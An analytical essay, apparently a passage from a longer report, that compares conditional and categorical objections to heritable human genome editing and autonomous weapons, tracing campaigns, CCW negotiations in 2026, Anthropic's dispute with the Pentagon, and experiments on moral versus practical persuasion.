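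Their members have a commercial interest in restricting heritable editing, since many develop treatments that edit patients' body cells, and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments. This helps explain why an industry would ask governments to restrict a related technology, though it doesn't weaken the safety argument.

A ten-year term is simpler to apply than the Lander proposal because nobody has to judge whether citizens agree, but it could expire while the technique is still dangerous. Later statements add conditions to the fixed term. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) oppose any use for at least ten years and want adequate ethical and legal frameworks in place before a moratorium ends.

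Investors have been less patient. *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (ifeng, 2026), a Chinese news article relaying a Financial Times report, reports that the San Francisco company Preventive raised nearly $30 million in 2025. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic screening for $9,999, is funding academic research on germline editing and hopes eventually to sell the technique. Two other American companies have closed without announcing a scientific breakthrough, Bootstrap Bio for lack of money and Manhattan Genomics after its founders fell out.

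Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. According to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026), the company wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. It is trying to produce the evidence that would meet a conditional objection. When other companies claimed in 2025 that the technology was ready, the three therapy bodies raised such an objection, replying in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) that nobody had demonstrated editing without adverse effects.

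### Whether the objections and the laws have held

The safety objection has weakened less than the investment suggests. In June 2026 scientists reported editing human embryos at the one-cell stage, when an edit has the best chance of reaching every later cell. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that some researchers worried the work would encourage others to go further. ISCT lists a Chemical & Engineering News story from the same week headlined "Base editing in human embryos fixes some mutations and creates others". Base editing, a newer method, still caused errors, though of different kinds.

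Scientific bodies' statements about the future of heritable editing have changed more than the evidence has. The organisers of the 2015 summit wanted both safety and broad social consensus before any clinical use. By 2018 the organisers of the second summit wanted to plan for trials. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to one for research "currently not permitted". Schennach considers this a shift from asking whether to edit embryos to asking how. People who objected only on grounds of safety and need would be expected to make this shift, because they have no reason to oppose preparing for a safe version.

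National law has moved less, and in China it became stricter. South Africa may be an exception. Its 2024 research guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, but lawyers disagree about whether a statute still forbids it. In the United States, *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House passed a fiscal 2027 bill in June 2026 that keeps the clause. The World Health Organization's 2021 governance framework for the technology remains voluntary. It was due for review after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no published assessment by the end of 2025.

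Article 13 has lasted for almost 30 years, but no clinic has had a safe method to offer in that time, so governments have given up little by keeping it. It has not faced the kind of pressure that Russia's invasion of Ukraine put on the mine ban. The American clause, whose defence is conditional, has survived since 2015 in the same easy circumstances. If a company such as Origin produced good safety data, Aderholt's stated reason for the clause would lose much of its force, and Congress could drop it in the next budget. European governments, by contrast, would have to amend a treaty or leave it, and Schennach's committee has already voted unanimously that safety would not be a sufficient reason.

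## Autonomous weapons: arguments from error and arguments from dignity

Opponents of autonomous weapons disagree about whether accurate targeting would make the weapons acceptable, much as opponents of heritable gene editing disagree about whether a ban should end once the technique is safe. Christof Heyns, a law professor in Pretoria, had raised the issue of autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2013 as its expert on unlawful killings. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) separated two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" People who ask only the first question have a conditional objection. Heyns thought machines should not hold the power of life and death even if they could choose targets properly.

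### The case from error

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that to follow the rule of distinction, a machine must tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and then work out whether the person carrying it is a lawful target. In many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and armed peacekeepers may be nearby. The law also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to keep fighting. A wounded soldier separated from his unit may look the same to a sensor as one lying in ambush.

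Civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in the fighting. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) describes the ICRC's three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause military harm, kill or injure protected people, or damage protected property. It must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. Someone who shoots in self-defence against an unlawful attack does not meet the last test. Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded a group campaigning for a ban, argues that applying these tests requires understanding people's intentions and circumstances.

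Attackers must also judge proportionality by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey discusses an easy and a hard version of this problem in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). Software might solve the easy version by choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school. The hard version is deciding whether the military advantage justifies any attack near the school.

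Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) draws evidence from software that already helps armies find targets. Some of this software relies on mobile phone data, which cannot show exactly where a phone is or who is carrying it. This is a good reason to distrust a weapon that would act on such data alone, but officers who rely on the same data can make the same mistakes.

Several of these authors went further and doubted that machines would ever manage such judgements. Sparrow thought in 2016 that machines would need human-level intelligence, and Sharkey saw no good reason to expect that anyone could train a machine to understand what is morally acceptable. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so claims about what it can never do are now weaker than claims about how reliable it is today.

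### Who answers for a wrongful killing

A court can try a soldier who murders a civilian, but it cannot punish a machine. The operator may have been unable to foresee what the machine would do, and Human Rights Watch also sees legal obstacles to suing the programmers. Heyns treats accountability as part of the right to life, so failing to hold anyone accountable for a wrongful killing is a second violation of that right.

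The accountability argument is also conditional, although its remedy is legal rather than technical. A government could make commanders liable for whatever their machines do, or compensate victims itself. Asaro warns that it may be unfair to blame an operator for a weapon's unpredictable behaviour, and wants states held accountable for designing and using such weapons. The argument therefore supports clear liability rules at least as well as it supports a ban.

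### Arkin's reply and the case against a ban

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has helped develop autonomous weapons, compares them with real soldiers. Soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully because they are frightened or angry. A robot has no such feelings and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain of its target. It may also have better sensors and combine information faster. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against coded rules of war and block any they forbid.

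Heyns accepted much of this. He called human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low" and agreed that autonomous weapons should be compared with people, not with perfection. He imagined a blind test in which experts would try to tell from the results of attacks whether a person or a machine had chosen the targets.

Sparrow replies that an ethical governor would not solve the problem of identifying targets. If the sensors misidentify an umbrella as a rifle, the governor will apply the rule for rifles. Asaro suggests another way to get the benefits Arkin describes. Remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, which removes much of their fear, and accurate software could advise a person who still decides whether to fire. This works only while the person can communicate with the weapon and has time to think. Submarines must avoid transmitting, enemies will attack communications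 satellites, and air combat may become too fast for human reactions. Advisory software would be least useful in these situations, which are also where armies have the strongest reasons to want autonomy.

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made a broader case against a ban in a 2012 essay that Asaro quotes at length. They thought autonomous weapons were certain to arrive, though gradually, and that the precision of some systems would save lives. They therefore considered a prohibition "unworkable as well as ethically questionable". They wanted the United States to shape international norms before other governments' expectations became fixed.

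Asaro answers the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable by arguing that armies need not adopt every weapon engineers can build. He adds that the bans on mines and cluster munitions made those weapons harder to produce profitably, even though some armies still use them. This is a good reply, but gradual development still makes a ban hard to draft. An operator may go from approving each shot to supervising several weapons at once without any single step looking like handing over the decision to kill. Asaro would fix the boundary early by requiring a person to be meaningfully involved each time a weapon uses lethal force.

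### The duty not to delegate killing

Anderson and Waxman found the moral objection hard to discuss because it ends in a principle that one "either accepts or does not". Asaro tries to support the principle by arguing that the law of war requires attackers to consider the lives they may take, as well as to sort people into categories. He adds that commanders can delegate authority to subordinates because each is a responsible person, and since a machine is not a responsible person, nobody may give it the authority to kill, however few mistakes it makes.

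Asaro also compares killing in war with a trial. He thinks a defendant would be entitled to have people consider the case and question whether the rules fit it, even if a program made better decisions than judges. The comparison shows that people can value human judgement for reasons other than accuracy, but soldiers in battle do not give their targets a hearing, so it does not show that an enemy soldier has the same claim to human judgement as a defendant.

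Heyns argues that letting a computer decide whom to kill treats that person as an object to destroy, with no chance of appealing to an enemy's humanity. In his view, this wrongs soldiers as well as civilians. He argues that it also compromises the dignity of the people on whose behalf the machine kills, because they no longer make the moral decision themselves. Sparrow is more cautious. He concludes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics suppose, but still strong enough to justify a prohibition. Human Rights Watch now argues from both error and dignity, and says the dignity objection would remain even if the machines made no errors.

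Heyns and Asaro propose narrower rules than their language may suggest. Heyns rejected a blanket ban on autonomy and would have allowed any system that remained under meaningful human control. But Asaro warns that a person who approves a list of targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton. He would require that person to have training, enough information, time to deliberate and responsibility for the result.

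### Why Rosert and Sauer put dignity first

The error argument had worked against mines and cluster munitions, but in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), published a year before their comparison of three campaigns, Rosert and Sauer advised opponents of autonomous weapons to shift their emphasis away from it. They supported a ban and agreed that existing machines could not identify civilians reliably.

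One worry was that a technical fix could undermine the case for a ban. Opponents were already using the prospect of more accurate machines to draw campaigners into "rather pointless" debates about hypothetical weapons. A campaign can avoid this problem if it wins a treaty in time, because a treaty stays in force even if its original justification no longer holds. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no treaty yet, so technical progress can still weaken their case.

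Rosert and Sauer also thought that stressing civilian deaths implies that machines may kill soldiers. That does not strictly follow, because someone can object to one wrong without approving of another. But a campaign that talks mainly about civilians gives governments little reason to protect soldiers from autonomous weapons.

The error argument's emphasis on civilian deaths also invites restrictions short of a ban. Governments could confine the weapons to the high seas or to marked "kill boxes" where they expect few civilians. For people who care only about errors that kill civilians, such a restriction may be exactly the right rule. It is inadequate, and counts against the error argument, only if killing soldiers by machine is also wrong.

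Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to lead with the claim that letting algorithms decide to kill is "unacceptable under any circumstances". They admitted that dignity is vague, but noted that lawyers also work with vague ideas of civilian status, proportionality and unnecessary suffering.

Those accused of setting morality against law replied that the two are closely connected but that the moral claim should come first. Campaigners often try to turn the moral claim into a legal one through the Martens clause, but the clause's meaning is disputed, so they then have to defend their reading of it.

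Another objection to the dignity argument is that the victim is dead whether a human or a machine did the killing. Rosert and Sauer quote Asaro's view that without an intentional decision such deaths are "meaningless and arbitrary". They add that a society in which no soldier bears the burden of killing may lose touch with humanitarian norms. This second point is a conditional argument, because it predicts how societies will behave and experience could prove it wrong. The claim about the victim does not depend on a prediction, but its defenders have to explain why death from a shell fired by someone miles away is less arbitrary.

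The last objection is that the CCW deals with the law of war, in which dignity plays a small part. They replied that dignity carries more weight in other UN bodies, such as the General Assembly, and that the talks might move there. They also cited polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. They considered the public's reaction mostly visceral, but such polls do not show which argument would change anyone's mind. Survey experiments address that question more directly.

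Their advice was about emphasis. They still favoured using "whatever valid argument there is".

### What dignity means, and whether ordinary weapons respect it

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticisms Sharkey sets out, thinks writers on autonomous weapons use "dignity" too loosely, applying it to the whole human species or to everything immoral. He would limit it to individuals and a few basic rights, such as freedom from severe humiliation and a minimum quality of life. On this view, autonomous weapons can violate the dignity of civilians who live in dread of them, but so can missiles and remotely piloted drones. Birnbacher thinks soldiers have a weaker complaint, since they know what war involves and may have been able to opt out.

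Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat trained in philosophy, tested two meanings of "dignity" in a 2018 post on an ICRC blog. If dignity is the value people have because they can govern their own lives, any weapon that kills them attacks it, autonomous or not. If dignity is a high rank that all humans share, perhaps a lower being offends it by killing a human. But then a virus would violate the dignity of everyone it killed, and someone would have to explain why an intelligent machine must rank below us. Pop advised leaving dignity out of the debate until people agree on what it means.

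Asaro's argument avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns the killer's duty. An autonomous weapon may do the same thing to the victim as a bullet, but nobody has decided that this particular person should die. Even here, autonomous weapons differ from ordinary ones in degree. A commander who shells a town may know less about who will die than one who sends out a machine programmed to attack a particular type of tank. Anyone who accepts the duty should therefore object to some old methods of war and may have to tolerate some autonomous weapons.

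### Accepting more deaths to avoid death by machine

The dignity argument is hardest to defend if the machines save lives. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, imagines an officer in a just war who must capture Point Delta. The only soldiers available are likely to attack civilians, but a futuristic machine could tell civilians from fighters very accurately. Kahn thinks that respect for dignity permits the officer to send the machine, and requires it if capturing Point Delta would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians. Kahn says the same of cases where disciplined soldiers are available but the machine would be even more accurate.

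Kahn grants that killing soldiers by machine may express contempt, as if they were vermin in a derelict building. But he considers this less serious than failing to protect civilians, which damages people's basic ability to direct their own lives. He admits that he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically", and an opponent could reject it. His cases also omit remotely operated weapons, which might protect civilians while a person approves each shot. He wrote in 2022 that existing machines could seldom, if ever, be expected to outperform good soldiers.

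Suppose a series of attacks will kill 200 enemy soldiers whichever method the army uses. Human troops would also kill 50 civilians, and autonomous weapons would kill 30. Using the machines would therefore save 20 lives, but they would kill 230 people in total, counting the soldiers. Let *w* be the extra wrong of a death by machine, as a fraction of the badness of a death. Refusing the machines is then better if 230 × *w* is greater than 20, so *w* must be above about 0.09.

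If the extra wrong applies only to civilians, the calculation becomes 30 × *w* against 20, so *w* must be above about 0.67. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether enemy soldiers have the dignity that Rosert and Sauer claim for them.

If the machines improved until they killed no civilians, they would save 50 lives and kill 200 soldiers, so refusing them would be better if *w* were above 0.25. Someone who sets *w* at 0.3 would refuse the machines however well they spared civilians, and would look like a categorical objector. The difference would appear if the machines spared soldiers too, perhaps by wounding or capturing them, as robots that need not protect themselves might do. If they killed 100 soldiers and no civilians, they would save 150 lives, and refusing them would be justified only if *w* were above 1.5. A strict categorical objector would still refuse them.

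Heyns took the strict position, but civilians near the fighting might disagree. If the 50 civilians in the example came from a town of 10,000, the first version of the machines would cut each resident's risk of death from 0.5% to 0.3%. A resident who preferred the lower risk would not obviously be misunderstanding her own dignity, and it is hard to explain why respect for her should override that preference.

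### Using several arguments together

Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity, but that the idea is too contested to be the only argument against them. It works as a "rallying cry" because people respond to it without a definition. She would combine it with arguments about what the machines can do and how they affect international security. Politicians may care most about security, lawyers and philosophers about human judgement, and AI researchers about technical limits. Sharkey herself finds the technical arguments most convincing.

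The security arguments weaken the claim that conditional objections expire as machines become more accurate. Governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers may start wars more readily, and opposing algorithms may interact in ways nobody predicted. Swarms of autonomous weapons might also destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could retaliate, which would give its enemy a reason to strike first. Better targeting would not remove these dangers and could make the last one worse. Rosert and Sauer mention strategic risks, but they argue for dignity mainly by comparing it with the argument about civilians.

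Combining the two arguments is risky if campaigners don't explain how they fit together. A campaign that has talked only about errors will seem to be changing its story if it turns to dignity once errors become rare. Human Rights Watch reduces this risk by saying in advance that accuracy alone would not make the weapons acceptable.

### Anthropic's refusal in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used the error argument against a customer, the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and complained that the contract language it was offered made "virtually no progress"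 on either, as Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", which is an objection of principle, although he added that the law had not caught up with AI. His objection to autonomous weapons was conditional. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most capable AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that they needed oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today".

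Anthropic refused use in autonomous weapons because current systems were not reliable enough and safeguards were lacking. Amodei appealed to the principle that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered troops and civilians, but that principle applies to any unsafe product. He did not claim that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity. Although he used moral language, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree, his objection was conditional. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei's statement implied that the refusal could end, but he did not say how reliable the weapons would have to be or who would judge.

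The Pentagon confirmed in a letter on 4 March that it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the government's two designations unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was weighing its options.

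The Pentagon found Anthropic's refusal unacceptable even though the objection was conditional, because it did not want any supplier to exclude lawful uses. It would probably have responded the same way to an objection based on dignity. Such an objection would also have prevented Anthropic from offering to help make autonomous weapons more reliable.

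## Autonomous weapons: from a call for a ban to rules in two tiers

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013 by demanding that governments ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies came to rely on them. By 2026 the coalition wanted a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

Stop Killer Robots changed its slogans less than its policy. On its website, the coalition still invites visitors to call for a "treaty banning killer robots", but summarises its policy as "new international law to ensure human control over force". Both phrases appear in the menus around the coalition's November 2026 news item *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

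Article 36, a British organisation in the coalition, introduced the idea of "meaningful human control". It gained support while the CCW's members discussed autonomous weapons, informally from 2014 to 2016 and then in a Group of Governmental Experts. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, prefers the word "regulation" to "ban", because most people expected new law to impose a duty to keep control over force, not to prohibit a category of weapon. The duty and the ban may be "two sides of the same coin", but a ban requires governments to agree on a description of the forbidden machines, while a duty requires them to agree on a standard of conduct, and they can then argue about what counts as "meaningful" control.

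### Why a total ban was hard to define

To attack a target, armed forces find it, fix its position, track it, select it and engage it. Many weapons, such as drones that fly between waypoints by satellite navigation, already perform some of these steps alone. An autonomous weapon performs all of them, including selecting and engaging, which the ICRC calls the critical functions. Engineers can add these functions to almost any weapon, and the sensors and software may be spread over several vehicles, so it can be unclear which parts make up the weapon.

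Some weapons have selected and attacked targets on their own for decades. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area and attacks radar transmitters without supervision. The Phalanx gun on warships and the Patriot missile system can fire at incoming missiles without a human command. A ban on all such weapons would have outlawed defences that protect soldiers and sailors and endanger few civilians. Some governments tried to exempt these defences by calling them "automatic", but engineers have no agreed boundary between automatic and autonomous. Sauer considers the search for a definition misconceived from the start, and says some governments used the lack of one as an excuse for delay.

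The amount of human involvement needed also depends on the setting. In Sauer's example, a frigate's defences can choose and shoot down anti-ship missiles and still be under human control if the crew switches them on briefly in open water. If a tank in a city used AI to aim its gun, a person who understands the situation would need to fire every shell.

Supporters of a total ban could have responded by listing exceptions, as the mine treaty does for anti-vehicle mines. But each exception would have had to specify the target, the place and the length of the operation, which would have made the treaty close to the two-tier proposal.

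### What each tier rests on

The ICRC wrote before the Review Conference that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* proposes two tiers of rules. The first would prohibit "unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly". The second would let armies use other autonomous weapons within limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situation and scale of use.

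The campaign proposes similar rules. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2024 essay, explains that the coalition would forbid weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, as well as weapons designed or used to target people. Other autonomous weapons would have to meet positive obligations.

The objection to unpredictable weapons is conditional. Commanders who can't foresee what a weapon will do can't be reasonably certain that an attack will comply with the principles of distinction and proportionality. In the essay, a system is predictable only if its user adequately understands both the system and the setting. If engineers made a particular weapon predictable in this sense, it would move from the forbidden tier to the restricted one.

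The objection to targeting people rests mainly on principle. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". The essay's proposal would forbid such targeting even where a person had meaningful control.

The ICRC has also defended this prohibition on conditional grounds. Spoljaric has cited the ethical risks and the potential harm to people whom the law protects. The ICRC's 2026 paper presents both prohibitions as covering weapons with an "unacceptable risk" of violating the law of war. A government that accepted only this legal reason could ask to lift the ban on targeting people once machines reliably recognised surrender, but a government that accepted the moral line could not.

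Even the rule based on principle is narrower than the argument from dignity. A weapon programmed to attack tanks also kills their crews, but it could fall into the restricted tier because it does not target people directly. Heyns's objection that a computer should not decide who dies seems to cover the crews as well.

### The text of September 2026

From 2024 the expert group worked on a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated system of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target by itself. This defines the weapon by what it does rather than by a type of hardware. The draft also replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

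The draft did not forbid weapons that target people. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* called that prohibition critical for protecting civilians, but expected no early agreement on it. Campaigners nevertheless supported the draft. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised its "structure of prohibitions and regulations" and urged governments to adopt it "in either its current form or a stronger one". Their support for a text that lacked their main categorical demand is a counterexample to critics' claim that people with categorical objections refuse partial agreements.

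The text that the group adopted by consensus on 4 September was weaker. American and Russian diplomats revised it heavily in the last 15 hours and removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation. A Xinhua article on the same investigation, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), adds that the diplomats also removed references to ethics and to human review of targets identified by AI. The United States and Russia each sent about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

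According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the final text provides that armies should use the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and excessive trust in the machine, and nobody can transfer responsibility to it. The ICRC complained that the group had confirmed general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not included.

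The deletions affected arguments about predictability, the basis of the conditional prohibition, and about ethics, the basis of the categorical one. American and Russian diplomats evidently did not find the conditional language much easier to accept.

### Thirty, 98 and 163 governments

Campaigners cite several figures for government support, and the figures measure different things.

| Governments | Date | What they supported |
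|---|---|---|
| **30** | 2020 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| **42** | September 2025 | Negotiations based on the expert group's draft |
| **163** | October 2026 | A UN resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on an "instrument" |
| **98** | November 2026 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |

The figure of 30 comes from a Human Rights Watch list. Sauer describes a group of about the same size, including 26 CCW members, as wanting immediate negotiations on a binding instrument, so the early figure may also combine different demands. In its headline, the coalition says that all 98 "support" a binding instrument, but Jurist notes that the count includes governments that are only open to negotiating one.

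The 163 votes came from the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. Since the CCW has only 128 parties, at least 35 of them came from countries outside it. The resolution asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A government that preferred voluntary guidelines could support that wording. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, and China was among the nine countries that abstained.

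The rise from 30 to 98 therefore does not show that support for a ban tripled. The committee votes are easier to compare. In 2023, 164 governments in the same committee supported a resolution that stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Three years later, almost as many voted for the stronger step of moving to negotiations.

### What governments wanted from the Review Conference

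Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a compromise in October. Governments would negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a faster schedule, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027.

Other European governments were more flexible. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records their positions at a preparatory meeting in September. France favoured combining prohibitions with regulations and would accept a mandate to negotiate, but promised to work towards a mandate everyone could support. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Britain asked for a mandate with broad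 support and did not call for negotiations.

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding instrument would be best, because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed finishing a first version by the end of 2029.

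Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, and it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

### The night of 20 November and the new mandate

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November, and the parties never adopted one. Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that favours a treaty, follows the text through the final night as the majority gave up one point after another.

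By Friday afternoon, Schialer's protocol had become a "framework protocol". The majority later offered an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", leaving its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the proposal no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

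The adopted mandate gives the expert group ten days of meetings in each of 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March. The group must write an instrument that sets out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how governments should carry it out. It will also consider whether that law needs to develop further. Its report, due in 2028, must recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Because the group works by consensus, any member can block that recommendation.

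This still goes further than the group's 2023 mandate, which covered only the "elements" of an instrument. The group must now write the instrument itself. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry as calling the outcome "a significant step forward". The ministry had reason to describe it favourably, since a Swiss ambassador presided over the conference.

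Stop Killer Robots had warned that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources", but the governments it was advising accepted the weaker mandate. The coalition had become flexible about how much a treaty should forbid, but it still insisted that the treaty be binding.

### Whether softer demands widened support

European governments with large armed forces probably found it much easier to support negotiations on the two-tier proposal than on a total ban. In 2019 Germany's foreign ministry described eleven non-binding principles as a "politically binding regulation". By September 2025 Germany and France were among 42 governments ready to negotiate on a draft that did not ban missile defences or weapons that target people.

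During the same years, armies began using more autonomous functions in Ukraine and elsewhere, AI improved quickly, and the UN and the ICRC made their joint appeal. Any of these could have persuaded governments that were unmoved in 2020. The demand changed and support grew gradually, so their timing does not show which caused the other.

Public opinion is not a clearer guide. In an October 2026 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. In an earlier poll, only 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, but the country, year and question were all different.

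### Whether any argument could have overcome the veto

Softer demands did not win over the main opponents. The proposal made at two in the morning committed nobody to binding law, but Russia still rejected it. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Restating the case in terms of dignity or civilian safety could hardly have changed those instructions that night.

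A CCW protocol binds only the governments that join it, so the United States and Russia could have allowed one and stayed out. They may have worried that a treaty among other countries would stigmatise weapons they intend to use. India, which wanted more time to deliberate, told the September meeting that governments should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies. If the United States and Russia shared this concern, a categorical argument would have made them more determined to block a treaty, because it stigmatises a weapon more directly than a conditional argument does.

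The need for consensus did not stop the laser protocol in 1995, because the main objector changed its policy after a Pentagon review. To repeat that, campaigners would have to convince Washington and Moscow that restrictions serve their security. Sauer makes this case. Autonomy depends largely on software, which rivals can copy or steal, so he doubts that any army could keep its lead for long, and he thinks the great powers have an interest in limits. He argues conditionally and says little about dignity. His argument suits these two governments better than the humanitarian arguments do, but it had not persuaded them by November 2026.

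The remaining option is to avoid the veto. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that governments could take a procedural route if consensus failed. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Governments could also negotiate through the General Assembly or on their own, as they did for the mine treaty.

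But some treaty supporters want to stay in the CCW. In September, South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate and, in the same statement, warned against moving the talks elsewhere. The count of 98 does not show how many governments would follow the campaign out of the CCW.

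## What experiments show about moral and practical arguments

Diplomats rarely explain which argument persuaded them, if any did. Researchers can test arguments more directly on the public by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Most of these experiments compare moral with practical wording, which is not the same as comparing categorical with conditional grounds.

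### Messages about surveillance and hiring

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, ran three experiments with American adults. In the first, 2,151 people read about crime surveillance technology. The second and third, with 1,590 and 1,015 people, were about hiring algorithms. In the first two experiments, participants read a neutral description, gave their opinions and returned at least a week later to read a second text. In the third, they did everything in one sitting.

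The control group read only the neutral description. The other groups also read arguments against the technology and an example of its drawbacks. The moral messages were about harm, lost freedom or unfair bias, and the practical ones were about the technology's high cost and inefficiency.

The researchers reported their results as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If the answers in both groups follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 56% of the time. The figure is about 64% for a *d* of 0.5, 71% for 0.8, and 50% when there is no effect.

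| Effect compared with the neutral text (*d*) | Moral messages | Practical messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Support for the technology** | −0.42 to −0.78 | −0.43 to −0.67 |
| **Moral conviction** | 0.16 to 0.55 | −0.10 to −0.20 |
| **Willingness to compromise in a paid game** | −0.16 | −0.06 |

Moral and practical messages reduced support for the technology by similar amounts, but moral messages strengthened people's moral conviction while practical messages weakened it. The researchers measured conviction by asking how closely people's position was connected to their core moral beliefs and their sense of right and wrong. In the first experiment, the weakening was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

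In the third experiment, people who read the practical message became more certain and more extreme in their views, even as their moral conviction fell. The moral message made people angrier and more disgusted, which may explain why their moral conviction rose.

Kodapanakkal and colleagues did not find the pattern they had expected, in which a message about harm would work best on people who already judged the technology by its harm, and a message about liberty would work best on people who cared about liberty.

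### The compromise game

In the third experiment, participants also played a negotiating game for money. The researchers told them that their partner held the opposite view of the hiring algorithm. Each player chose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and they reached a deal only if both chose the same policy. Policies closer to the partner's view gave the partner a larger share of the payoff, so the share a player offered measured willingness to compromise.

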